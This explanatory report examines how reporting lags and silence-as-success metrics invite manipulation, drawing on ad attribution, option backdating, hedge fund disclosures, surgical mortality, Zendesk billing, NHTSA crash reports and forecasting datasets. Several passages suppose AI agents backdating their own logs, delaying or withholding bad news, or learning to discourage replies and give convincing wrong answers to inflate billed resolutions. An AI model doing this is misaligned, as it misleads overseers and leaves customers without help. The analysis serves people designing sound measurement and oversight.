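A shorter window makes flooding harder, but only slightly. If the measurement firm in the flooding example cuts its window from seven days to one, the network's credited installs fall from 1,000 to about 143. The network can regain them all by reporting a false click for each phone every day. Its ratio of installs to clicks then falls from 0.5% to 0.07%, which might make the fraud easier to spot. With the shorter window, an honest network also loses credit when its ad takes two days to persuade someone.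 Injected clicks come seconds before someone first opens the app, so they fall within almost any window.

Apple's attribution systems deliberately delay their reports to protect privacy. In older versions, the phone waits until 24 hours after the app last updated its record of what the user had done, then adds a random delay of up to 24 hours, according to Apple's *Receiving ad attributions and postbacks*. Adjust says newer versions can take up to 144 hours to send later reports. Mobile Dev Memo's *Unpacking the WWDC AdAttributionKit updates* explains that the timers delay reports until Apple can judge whether the crowd is large enough to keep the user anonymous, and blames the timers for the failure of Apple's earlier system.

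Apple's *Measuring performance of ads on the App Store* describes a system that reports installs after a random delay but still credits the last-clicked ad. A random delay would discourage late claims only if it hid when claims closed, and Apple's doesn't, because it starts after the install. The delay also makes it harder for advertisers to see how much time passed between click and install.

The older timer can also make the delay depend on the outcome. Each update restarts the 24-hour wait, so if an app updates the record whenever a user does something valuable, it will receive reports on its most active users last. An advertiser that judges a campaign on early reports may then undervalue the ads that attract those users.

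### Testing whether the ad caused the sale

Advertisers use a randomised test, which they call an incrementality test, to measure how many extra sales or installs an ad causes. They show the ad to one random group of people, withhold it from another, and compare the total installs in each. The totals include every install, whoever claims the credit, so false clicks cannot change the result.

Suppose an advertiser divides a million people into two equal groups. The group that can see a network's ads installs the advertiser's app 5,200 times and the other group 5,000 times, so the ads caused about 200 installs. If last-click attribution credits the network with 1,000 installs in the first group, about 800 of them would have happened anyway. Any installs credited to the network in the second group would also be suspect, because nobody there saw its ads.

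The same method could settle PayPal's argument about coupons. A shop could hide the extension's window from a random half of shoppers and compare how many in each half completed a purchase. The affiliates' test purchases could not measure the window's effect, because their expert intended to buy either way.

The main weakness of such a test is statistical noise. The difference of 200 installs has a 95% margin of error of about 198, so the ads may have caused anywhere from almost no installs to nearly 400. With four million people and the same rates, the margin is still about half the estimated effect. The test also has to run long enough for slow buyers to act, and a partner that recognises it can behave well until it ends.

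A test does not show which individual installs the ads caused, so an advertiser that pays per install still needs a credit rule. It could keep last-click attribution and pay a fifth of the usual fee, since the ads caused about a fifth of the credited installs. But the network could then double its income until the next test by doubling its false claims. Paying for the measured difference would remove that incentive, but in the smaller test a network whose ads caused 200 installs could easily be paid for 100 or 300.

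## What do people do when they are paid or judged on reported results?

Most of the evidence on advertising fraud comes from lawsuits, which cannot show how common it is. Economists have better data on company executives, hedge fund managers and venture capitalists, who can also gain from the timing of reports. In all three groups, reports shift in their favor, though sometimes only slightly. A study of surgical deaths found no such shift, but its main test had little chance of detecting one.

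### Choosing a grant date with hindsight

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Companies usually set that price at the market price on the day of the grant, because US accounting and tax rules long favoured doing so. The lower the share price on the grant date, the more the option is worth. Suppose an executive receives options on 100,000 shares when the price is $50. If the company claims to have made the grant three weeks earlier, when the price was $40, the executive is $1 million better off on paper.

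Backdating of this kind works only if nobody outside the company knows about the grant when it happens. Heron and Lie explain in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* that executives once had until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. A grant dated in January could go unreported for more than a year. From August 29, 2002, the SEC required executives to report grants within two business days.

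Backdating stock options differs somewhat from delaying bad news, because a company that backdates is reporting its own action, the grant. The grant's value depends on what the share price does next, and the long reporting lag let a company see those prices before it committed to a date. An AI agent that keeps its own log could do something similar by waiting to see how a decision turned out before recording when it made the decision.

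In 2003 the SEC alleged that an administrator at Peregrine Systems had looked back over the months between board meetings and picked the day with the lowest share price as the grant date for stock options. According to the SEC, Peregrine understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result. But a single well-timed grant is weak evidence of backdating, because the timing could be luck.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?*, therefore looked for a pattern across 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they took the return on the shares over the 20 trading days after the grant date and subtracted the return over the 20 days before it. If companies choose dates without regard to the price, about half of these differences should be negative. If a company picks a low point in hindsight,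 the price has fallen before the date and risen after it, so the difference is positive. Suppose companies manipulate a fraction p of grants and all of those have positive differences. The fraction of negative differences, q, is then half of the remaining grants:

q = (1 − p) / 2

Rearranging gives p = 1 − 2q. About 43% of the differences were negative, which implies that companies had manipulated roughly 14% of all grants.

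The table covers the grants for which companies had both a motive and an opportunity, namely those that were at the money and did not fall on the same date every year.

| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 29, 2002 | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| From August 29, 2002 | 6,494 | 10.0% |
| Of these, filed within two business days | 5,002 | 7.0% |
| Of these, filed late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

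The estimates could include other practices, such as granting options shortly before good news or after a fall in the price. Neither practice requires a reporting lag, so both should also show up in grants that executives reported at once. The estimate for grants filed within a day is only 0.3%, which suggests that most of the manipulation was backdating, although companies that file so quickly may be more scrupulous in general.

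If anything, the method undercounts backdated grants, because it misses one whenever the 20-day comparison doesn't capture the low point. For grants filed exactly two days after their official date, Heron and Lie could narrow the comparison to two days on either side, and the estimate rose from 9.9% to 11.8%.

### Did the two-day rule cause the fall?

The drop from 23.0% to 10.0% has other possible causes. The rule came out of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the failures of Enron and WorldCom, so executives were already facing more scrutiny. The internet bubble had also burst, and backdating pays best when share prices swing widely. Before the rule, the estimate was 29.0% for companies with volatile shares, compared with 13.6% for those with stable ones.

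After controlling for volatility, industry, company size and calendar year, Heron and Lie still found a significant fall for grants filed on the second business day. Because they controlled for year, this result comes from comparing grants dated before and after August 29 within 2002. That comparison removes slower market changes but not the effects of the scandals, some of which broke that year. In a smaller sample for which they knew the company's auditor, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

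Comparing late with prompt filers avoids this problem, because both groups faced the same conditions. However, late filing may be a result of backdating. A company that decides on March 20 to date a grant March 1 has already missed the filing deadline. Late filers also tended to be smaller and younger companies, which may have been more careless about rules in general. The 13-point gap therefore can't be attributed to lateness alone.

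Even so, the combined evidence that the reporting lag made backdating possible is strong. Heron and Lie's earlier paper found that the price pattern that suggests backdating disappeared for grants reported within a day and tended to grow with the length of the delay. General scrutiny of executives would not explain why the pattern varied with the delay.

Companies could still manipulate grants under the rule, either by picking the better of two prices within the two days allowed or by ignoring the deadline. Grants filed late made up 23% of all grants after August 2002 but, on these estimates, about 46% of the manipulated ones. Compliance with the deadline rose from 66% in the last months of 2002 to 87% in 2005.

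### Hedge funds that report bad months late

Hedge fund managers have more freedom than executives because nobody requires them to publish their results. Many still send their monthly returns to commercial databases to attract investors. The outcome occurs at the end of the month, and the manager decides when to report it.

The hedge fund databases do not record when each return was reported. Aragon and Nanda (2017), in *Strategic Delays and Clustering in Hedge Fund Reported Returns*, therefore downloaded one of them on 1,257 days between 2009 and 2014 and noted when each return first appeared. Their main sample has 208,828 monthly returns from 7,691 funds. The average reporting lag was 16 days.

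Funds took longer to report bad months. When a fund's ranking among similar funds fell by one standard deviation, its reporting lag grew by 2.14%, after allowing for the fund's usual delay and for conditions in its type of investment that month. On a 16-day lag, that is about eight hours. The effect is statistically very clear because the sample is so large, but an investor would hardly notice it.

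Some managers seem to deliberately hold back a bad month's return until they can report it with a better one, which the averages don't show. Funds reported about 10% of monthly returns in a batch with at least one other month's. In these batches, returns for the earlier months were on average 0.24 percentage points worse than those of similar funds, and returns for the later months were 0.21 points better. The pattern was strongest among young and small funds, for which a single bad month does more damage to a short record.

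If April is bad too, the manager may never report either month. Aragon and Nanda estimate that such missing months inflate average returns in the database by 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points a year. Waiting longer will not reveal these censored outcomes. A researcher who studied only the reported returns would conclude that late reporters usually recover.

One innocent explanation for some of the delay is that managers may need longer to value assets that rarely trade, particularly in a bad month. Funds with such assets do report more slowly. Comparing funds of the same type in the same month should remove problems common to a whole market, and the link between bad returns and delay was significant in nine of eleven types. However, a fund's own holdings may still have become hard to value at the same time as they lost money.

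### When delay pays a fund manager

Delayed reporting hurts a fund because investors treat it as a bad sign. Aragon and Nanda estimated how money moved in and out of funds in the month after three months of good or bad performance. The table uses their estimates to show the effect on net investment, as a share of the fund's assets, for a fund with an average reporting lag and for one whose lag is a standard deviation longer.

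| Recent performance | Average lag | Long lag |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | −0.35% |
| One standard deviation below average | −0.62% | −0.61% |
| Two standard deviations below average | −1.24% | −0.87% |

A long lag weakens investors' reaction to bad results, but the lag itself costs the fund 0.35%. The two effects cancel when results are about one standard deviation below average, so delay helps the fund only when results are worse than that. Where investors can withdraw their money quickly, the break-even point is 1.66 standard deviations below average. The estimates come from observed differences between funds and months rather than an experiment, and managers may have told their existing investors the results privately. Still, the estimates suggest why the average delay is so small, since most months' results are not bad enough to be worth delaying.

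Investors had good reason to be suspicious, because the slowest fifth of funds went on to earn about 3% a year less than the fastest fifth, after adjusting for risk.

### Returns that change after publication

Managers can also report on time and change the figure later. Patton (2016), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, summarises work with Ramadorai and Streatfield that compared successive copies of hedge fund databases from 2007 to 2011. Of 12,128 funds, 44.9% changed at least one past monthly return by 0.01 percentage points or more, and 21.3% changed one by at least one percentage point, which is more than the average monthly return of 0.62%.

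Funds revised their returns in both directions, but downward revisions were more common and larger, so the returns investors first saw were too favourable on average. *The Reliability of Voluntary Disclosures*, an early draft of the study (Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield, 2011), describes an unnamed fund that reported a double-digit gain in the last quarter of 2008, which put it in the top tenth of all funds. A few months later the fund changed the gain to a large loss, and it closed in 2009.

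Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* objected that managers routinely adjust preliminary figures and that investors expect them to. That reasonably explains the smallest changes but works less well for changes of a full point, and honest estimates should not lean so consistently towards good news. Nearly half of the revisions were to returns more than a year old, when most valuations should already have been settled. Patton found that obvious data-entry errors could explain less than 2% of revisions.

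Funds that had revised their records later earned about 3.6% a year less than funds that had not. The revisions were therefore at least a warning of lower returns, although they don't prove that any particular manager meant to mislead.

Correcting a figure later does little for someone who has already acted on it. An investor who joined the unnamed fund because of its 2008 gain was in the same position as a developer who trains on a label and then corrects it.

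### Venture capitalists who postpone failure

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and, some years later, raises its next fund. Investors judge the firm partly on the fund it is still running. Its evaluation window therefore effectively ends when it finishes raising the new fund, and it would prefer its failures to come after that.

In *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay*, Chakraborty and Ewens found that venture capital firms delay revealing bad news about their companies until they have raised a new fund. Write-offs, in which a firm gives up on a company, doubled once the firm had finished raising the fund. Firms also put more money into their weaker companies after that point. Chakraborty and Ewens concluded that the results were not explained by firms releasing bad news in bundles or being too busy with the new fund to look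 after the old one.

Part of the doubling occurs because older funds have more failures anyway. The online appendix analyses 7,813 rounds of investment in 3,936 companies, and in most of its models that control for the fund's age, the rise is roughly 30% to 40%. A comparison with firms that never raised another fund also suggests a rise, but the result is just short of statistical significance.

The appendix also suggests that the timing of write-offs depends partly on how much control a venture firm has over a company. Several firms usually share ownership, so one may be unable to keep the company alive alone. When all of a company's investors were at the same stage of fundraising, the write-off rate was about 73% higher after the new fund closed than before, compared with only about 4% higher when they were at different stages.

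The failure dates are approximate because no register records when a start-up fails. Chakraborty and Ewens relied on the last known contact with the company or its investors and the last year in which it paid state registration fees. These dates can be up to a year too late, which could move some failures from before the closing to after it. Chakraborty and Ewens report that making the least reliable dates six months earlier made no difference.

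A venture capitalist who keeps paying a failing company's bills delays both the failure and the report of it. A developer who watched only for slow reports would miss the equivalent behaviour in an agent, because each failure could be reported as soon as it occurred. Delaying a failure is also more wasteful than backdating, which requires only a false date. Chakraborty and Ewens found that the delay was costly for the funds' investors.

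### Deaths just after day 30

Hospitals and insurers often judge surgery by the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. A hospital could improve its figures by keeping a dying patient on life support until day 31. If hospitals did this often, deaths should rise just after day 30.

Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day...*, checked whether death rates rose after day 30 in 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They compared each hospital's daily death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35. They found no statistically significant increase at any hospital and concluded that the results support the integrity of the 30-day measure.

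The test was too weak to support that conclusion. It appears to compare five daily rates with five others by ranking all ten. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranks into two groups of five, so even if every later day were deadlier than every earlier one, the p-value would be about 2/252, or 0.008. Qiu and colleagues required a p-value of 0.00029 or less because they were testing 158 hospitals at once. If they ran the test this way, no hospital could have met that threshold, however many patients died on day 31. Their abstract names a different test, which pairs the days, but with five pairs its smallest possible p-value is even larger, about 0.06.

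The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence. It showed no dramatic drop around day 30, but Qiu and colleagues judged this by eye and could have missed a modest effect. They also cite a study by Hua and colleagues that found no jump in deaths after day 30 among heart bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York.

Both the test and the curve left out patients who died after leaving the hospital, and hospitals have more control over when patients leave than over when they die. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of 22 studies of death rates, describes a study by Baker and colleagues of what happened after hospitals' results became public. In that study, deaths in hospital fell for most conditions, while deaths soon after discharge rose. Hospitals may have been sending patients home earlier for reasons unrelated to the reporting, but a measure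 that includes only deaths in hospital would show an improvement either way.

### Why hospitals might not wait for day 31

Quite possibly, few hospitals manipulate the date of death. The rewards were small in 2010 and 2011, when the 30-day measure affected reputations more than payments. Prolonging life support usually requires relatives and several staff members to cooperate, and it can cause the patient further suffering. Most doctors would consider doing this for the sake of a statistic a serious breach of duty. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

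Hospitals also have at least two easier ways to improve their figures, neither of which would be detected by a search for deaths on day 31. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that some New York heart surgeons turned away high-risk patients after the state published their death rates. British hospitals recorded a sharply rising share of deaths as palliative care, which lowers a hospital's apparent death rate compared with the rate predicted from its patients' conditions.

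A 30-day window can also miss a lot of harm when nobody is gaming it. *Validity and significance of 30-day mortality rate as a quality indicator* found that, for cancer operations in Japan, the window captured between 38.7% and 53.3% of deaths related to surgery, depending on the operation. Capturing 90% required a window of 120 to 150 days. Missing these deaths need not change how hospitals rank if the share missed is similar at each. *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality* (Mittel, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that extending the window to 90 days did not change the assessment of bypass surgery in New York.

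### What separates the cases

Comparisons within each group are more informative than comparisons between executives, fund managers and surgeons, who differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. The clearest comparisons within groups concern control over the report. When option grants fell on the same date each year, so that no one could choose the date, an estimated 0.9% were manipulated. Venture capitalists delayed write-offs mainly when their co-investors had the same reason to wait.

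People also manipulate reports more often when they stand to gain more. Companies with volatile shares backdated option grants about twice as often as those with stable shares, and young hedge funds were more likely to wait for a better month to report their returns.

Backdating was unlikely to be detected. Heron and Lie estimate that 29.2% of the companies in their sample, or about 2,270, manipulated at least one grant. By March 2007, when the scandal was well under way, only 257 companies had announced an internal review or come under government investigation. Hedge funds with recently audited accounts reported about 14% faster than others, but they did so for good months as well as bad, which may just mean that they were better run.

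Professional norms are the hardest condition to assess because none of these studies measured them. Heron and Lie speculate that backdating spread partly because many of the people involved were unsure whether it was illegal. Nobody could have had the same doubt about keeping a patient alive to meet a target, which may partly explain the difference.

The frequencies among people can't be used to estimate how often AI agents would do the same. The lesson about control applies best to AI agents because it doesn't depend on motives. An agent that cannot choose the recorded date of an action cannot backdate it, even if it would otherwise have learned to.

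The thought of prison or a ruined career may deter an executive, but a penalty influences an agent's training only if the developer applies it to the reward. If the developer catches only obvious misreporting, training will favour less obvious misreporting. Heron and Lie note that a company could similarly disguise backdating by choosing the second-lowest price instead of the lowest.

An agent may have learned from human writing that falsifying a record is wrong, which could restrain it the way professional norms restrain people. Studies of executives and fund managers can't show whether that restraint would last if training rewarded falsification.

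Investors took silence from hedge fund managers as a bad sign, so delaying a report was worthwhile only for managers with particularly bad results. Many AI agents would not face that penalty. If a developer counts silence as success, an agent could gain by withholding even mildly bad news.

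## What happens when the absence of a complaint counts as success?

Zendesk, which sells customer service software, charges for its AI agents by the number of problems they resolve, and it often infers a resolution from a customer's silence. US regulators face a similar problem with cars that partly drive themselves, because a crash may stay out of the official record until someone tells the carmaker about it. In both cases, a failure may go uncounted unless someone reports it, which gives companies a reason to prefer silence. That doesn't prove that any company has encouraged silence or trained an AI system to encourage it.

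### How Zendesk counts a resolution

Zendesk bills for "automated resolutions", conversations in which the AI agent solves the customer's problem without a human agent. The rules vary by channel and product.

| Channel | When Zendesk decides | What counts as a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging, standard agent | After 72 hours of inactivity | An AI check finds the reply relevant, and the customer confirms the fix, receives help articles or finishes a scripted answer; without feedback, an AI model evaluates the conversation |
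| Messaging, advanced agent | 2 hours after the first message by default, 72 at most | No human takes over, and the conversation passes an AI check |
| Email, advanced agent | 72 hours after the first message | The agent replies, no human takes over, and the conversation passes an AI check |
| Automatic reply suggesting an article | Within 72 hours | The customer closes the request, or opens the article and nobody adds a reply |
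| Automatic reply chosen by the message's topic, tone or language | After 72 hours | Nobody adds a reply |

The evidence is weakest under the last rule, because a customer who never opened the email would meet its conditions. Zendesk describes an AI check as a general feature of its billing, but its conditions for automatic replies don't mention one.

A customer may stop replying because the answer worked, or because they gave up, telephoned instead or switched to a competitor. Zendesk counts each conversation separately, even when the same person uses several channels. A chat could therefore count as resolved even though the customer abandoned it and sent an email the next day.

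For the advanced agents, the AI check evaluates the text of the conversation. It can detect an irrelevant answer or a customer's message that the problem remains, but not anything that happens afterwards. Suppose an agent promises a refund within five working days and the refund never arrives. After two hours or three days, Zendesk would decide whether to bill, before anyone could know whether the agent had solved the problem.

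Zendesk's pricing also creates an incentive not to pass customers to human agents, because a conversation that goes to one can no longer count as an automated resolution. Zendesk earns nothing for the conversation when an AI agent passes on a customer it can't help, but it might earn a fee if the AI agent gives a plausible wrong answer and the customer gives up.

### What an agent could gain from silence

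In a hypothetical month, 1,000 customers contact an AI agent. It solves 600 of their problems, and those customers don't write again. Of the other 400, 250 ask for a human and 150 give up without saying so. The AI check passes 95% of the solved cases and 40% of the cases where the customer gave up, so the company bills for 570 real resolutions and 60 false ones.

The developer then tunes the agent to increase the number of billed resolutions. The agent might learn to discourage replies by repeatedly asking for the same details or making it hard to reach a human. If half of the customers who would have asked for a human now give up, there are 125 more silent failures. Or the agent might learn to write more convincing answers, so that the check passes 80% of silent failures instead of 40%.

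| Agent's behaviour | Problems solved | Silent failures | Resolutions billed without an AI check | Resolutions billed with an AI check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 150 | 750 | 630 |
| Discourages replies | 600 | 275 | 875 | 680 |
| Writes more convincing answers | 600 | 150 | 750 | 690 |
| Does both | 600 | 275 | 875 | 790 |

With the check, an agent gains 50 resolutions by discouraging replies, down from 125. But the check also makes convincing answers profitable, which they were not when silence alone counted as a resolution. An agent that discouraged replies and gave convincing answers would increase the bill by a quarter without solving any more problems.

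The real gain depends on how often silent customers still have a problem, which the number of billed resolutions doesn't measure. A company could estimate this by contacting a random sample of silent customers. Checking whether they sought help through other channels would also help, but it would miss anyone who gave up.

TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that Zendesk promised independent verification of every resolution when it presented its outcome-based pricing at its annual conference. Zendesk's own AI evaluation model does the verification, so the company that earns the fee also controls the check. Businesses that pay the fees have a reason to challenge false resolutions, especially if they are losing customers. This arrangement leaves room for gaming, but it is not evidence that Zendesk's agents discourage replies or that its check is lenient.

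### Crashes just after the driver takes over

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order covers self-driving vehicles and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. It originally applied to Level 2 crashes that involved a death, a hospital-treated injury, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

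NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers any crash in which the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. If the order covered only crashes in which the system was on at impact, the company would have nothing to report when its system returned control to the driver half a second before impact. Responsibility would pass to whoever acted last, much as credit does under last-click attribution.

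NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the 30 seconds allow for the handover between the system and the driver, and for possible confusion about which is in control. A car at 70 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in that time. A system would have to give up control that far in advance to keep a crash out of the record, and an attentive driver would usually then have time to respond.

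The rule also includes some crashes that the system did nothing to cause. A driver might switch it off, drive normally for 20 seconds and then crash because of an unrelated mistake. Including these crashes matters little to NHTSA, which uses the reports as an early warning and investigates further where necessary, but it would matter more if the count determined a reward.

Late handovers do happen. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

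The drivers could do little in the last second before impact, but many had time to act earlier. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. A record of who was in control at impact would have shown little about how the car and driver came to crash.

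The finding does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame. NHTSA gave no reason for the handovers. A system might give up control because it has only just detected an obstacle it can't handle, or because the driver or another safety system has intervened. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of these crashes. According to NHTSA's lists, twelve of the sixteen crashes happened before the reporting order, so those handovers can't have been attempts to evade it. Even after the order took effect, a handover in the last second would not have removed a crash from the count.

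### A duty that begins with notice

The 30-second rule determines which crashes a company must report, but the duty begins only when the company receives notice. Under NHTSA's definition, notice can come from any source, including the vehicle, a news story, a customer or a lawsuit, and the company must act even on an unverified allegation. But the order does not require carmakers to build cars that alert them to crashes.

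The reporting lag therefore has two parts. The first runs from the crash until the company learns of it, and the second from then until the company tells NHTSA. The order sets a deadline only for the second.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how long the first part can be. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In both crashes, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 miles an hour.

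The first crash killed a driver in San Antonio on February 24. Ford learned of it 13 days later, when its staff saw a forum post by the Mach-E's driver, who had survived. It obtained the police report and notified NHTSA the next day. The second crash killed two people in Philadelphia on March 3. Ford learned of it 32 days later, when NTSB investigators contacted it for details. The investigators had heard about the crash from a police officer who asked whether they had experience with BlueCruise.

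Ford learned of a crash in San Antonio almost two weeks after it happened and reported it one day later, so a stricter reporting deadline would have made almost no difference.

Ford already collected data from its cars, but not in a form that identified these crashes. One program recorded how drivers used BlueCruise but did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car tried to call emergency services about two seconds after the crash, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB found that Ford had not designed these programs to meet the reporting order. It did not find that Ford had avoided collecting the data to keep its crash count low.

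### Why the best-informed company looks worst

Carmakers differ in what they learn about their cars, which can distort comparisons between them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford submitted 35 reports of crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance, and Tesla submitted 2,439, about 85% of the total. Nine carmakers submitted fewer than ten each.

The NTSB attributes part of this difference to how the companies find out about crashes. The source for 83% of Tesla's reports was data the car sent automatically. Ford's most common known source was the driver or the driver's representative, who accounted for 16 of its 35 reports. Automatic data may have been the original source for only two of Ford's reports.

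Tesla's systems may also crash more often, or its customers may use them more. We can't tell from the counts because they don't include the miles driven with each system on. But Level 2 systems are common in other makes. A study of carmakers that represent 80% of the US passenger fleet, not including Tesla, found that more than half of their 2023 models had the equipment needed for Level 2. The NTSB concluded that companies were probably underreporting Level 2 crashes.

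Ranking carmakers by the crash reports they must file with NHTSA would penalise companies for detecting crashes involving their own cars. NHTSA warns that it did not design its reporting order for direct comparisons between technologies. A business that had to disclose only the AI agent failures it knew about would have a similar incentive to keep poor logs.

There are two main proposals for closing the gap. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls the reliance on notice "a significant weakness". It proposes that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance should have a duty to find and report crashes.

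Under the Consumer Reports proposal, a company could not avoid the duty by ignoring data it could obtain, but it might avoid it by building cars that send no data. The NTSB's proposal would prevent that for new cars, but it would not cover cars already on the road, including those that could send the data.

### What NHTSA changed and what it kept

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies now have five days after receiving notice, instead of one, to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital-treated injury or a vulnerable road user. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash solely because a vehicle was towed away.

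NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes, so the extra four days probably do little harm. The change does not affect the much longer delays that can occur before a company receives notice.

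The amendment also made silence harder to interpret. Companies that had received no notice of new crashes and had no updates to earlier reports used to confirm this to NHTSA every month, but now they send nothing. The confirmation could not reveal crashes the company did not know about, but it let NHTSA tell a company with nothing to report from one that had failed to file. NHTSA still looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

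In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval from the White House budget office to continue collecting the reports for three years. It kept the 30-second rule and the definition of notice. It rejected suggestions that someone verify reports before companies submit them, because verification would delay information that investigators need while the evidence is fresh. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and said it would reconsider the 30-second threshold as part of that work.

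### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

Reports can be late even when data is collected automatically. In August 2025, as Claims Journal reported, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because some of its crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists about 120 reports with potentially concerning delays. NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash and when the first employee learned of it. It also asked about system outages, and about faulty components that might have stopped cars from sending data. Tesla had until November 6 to respond. The letter makes no finding that Tesla broke the rules.

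NHTSA also wrote that it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might not have passed on. It asked the company to list any such cases. Missing reports would be more serious than late ones, because someone relying on NHTSA's records would not know that the crashes had happened.

For the late reports, the date of notice could decide whether Tesla met its deadlines. If a faulty component stopped a car from sending its data, Tesla may have had no notice and therefore no duty to report. If the data reached Tesla but nobody looked at it, its defence would be much weaker, because NHTSA's definition of notice includes information received from the vehicle in any form.

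## How do resolution dates distort the training and testing of AI forecasters?

An AI forecaster is a language model that estimates the probabilities of future events, such as election results and resignations. Its developers can train it on what later happens, and they rarely need a customer or a carmaker to report the outcome. However, when they learn the answer to a question often depends on what the answer is.

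### Yes can come early, but no has to wait

A question resolves when someone records its answer. "Will the prime minister resign by December 31?" can resolve yes on any day of the year, but it can resolve no only when the year ends. The delay therefore depends on the outcome, even if everyone hears the news at once.

Suppose there are 100 questions about whether various events will happen within a year, and each event has a 50% chance of happening, at a constant rate. The chance that an event has not happened after six months is √0.5, or 71%, so by then about 29 of the questions have resolved yes and none has resolved no. A forecaster trained only on the resolved questions would learn that the answer is always yes.

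Older questions reduce this early-resolution bias but don't eliminate it. Suppose a website opens 100 such questions a month for two years. Of the 1,200 from the first year, 600 have resolved yes and 600 no. Of the 1,200 from the second year, about 334 have resolved yes and the rest are still open. So 61% of the resolved questions resolved yes. A model trained on them would learn to overestimate the probability of these events, and a perfect forecaster who said 50% every time would appear to underestimate it.

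In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a perfect forecaster on 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check made before the last deadline passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but all 35 had resolved yes. Including them raised the share of events that happened, relative to forecasters' predictions, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift would be larger in a collection with more recent questions.

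Lehmann's remedy is to exclude every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. This resembles scoring all actions at the same age. Advertisers' corrections for late sales could in principle allow the open questions to be included. However, these corrections require estimating how quickly events happen, which is hard for one-off political events.

The wording of questions can also cause bias. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, recommends in its instructions to an AI question writer asking whether something will happen before a given date. Such questions can resolve yes early, but they cause no bias if the evaluator waits until all the deadlines have passed before scoring any of them.

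### When the date of the test gives away the answer

Developers often test forecasters on past events because waiting for new ones takes months. In such a backtest, the forecaster sees only information from before a chosen date and predicts what happened next. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the choice of questions can reveal the answers.

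Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025, on a question that already has an answer, can rule out yes, because her death could settle the question early but a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

A test can leak answers in this way even when half of them are yes and half are no. Suppose the website opens its 100 questions on the first of each month, each with a deadline exactly a year later. A developer collects every question that resolved in December and tests a forecaster on them, giving it the information known on December 1.

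| Deadline | Resolved yes in December | Resolved no in December |
|---|---|---|
| End of December | 3 | 50 |
| Later | 47 | 0 |

A forecaster that knew nothing about the events could get 97 of the 100 questions right by answering yes whenever the deadline is after December and no otherwise. The test still looks balanced because half the answers are yes.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing datasets. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early and so needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a dataset of questions that had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

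They propose keeping a question only if the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. In the December example, this leaves the 53 questions with deadlines at the end of the month. Three of them (5.7%) resolved yes, almost exactly the true chance that an event happens in the last month of its year. The filter works here, but it discards nearly half the questions.

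That problem is growing. A fair backtest needs events from after the model's training data ends, and Paleka and colleagues note that developers now release models sooner after that date. This leaves less time for questions to open and reach their deadlines.

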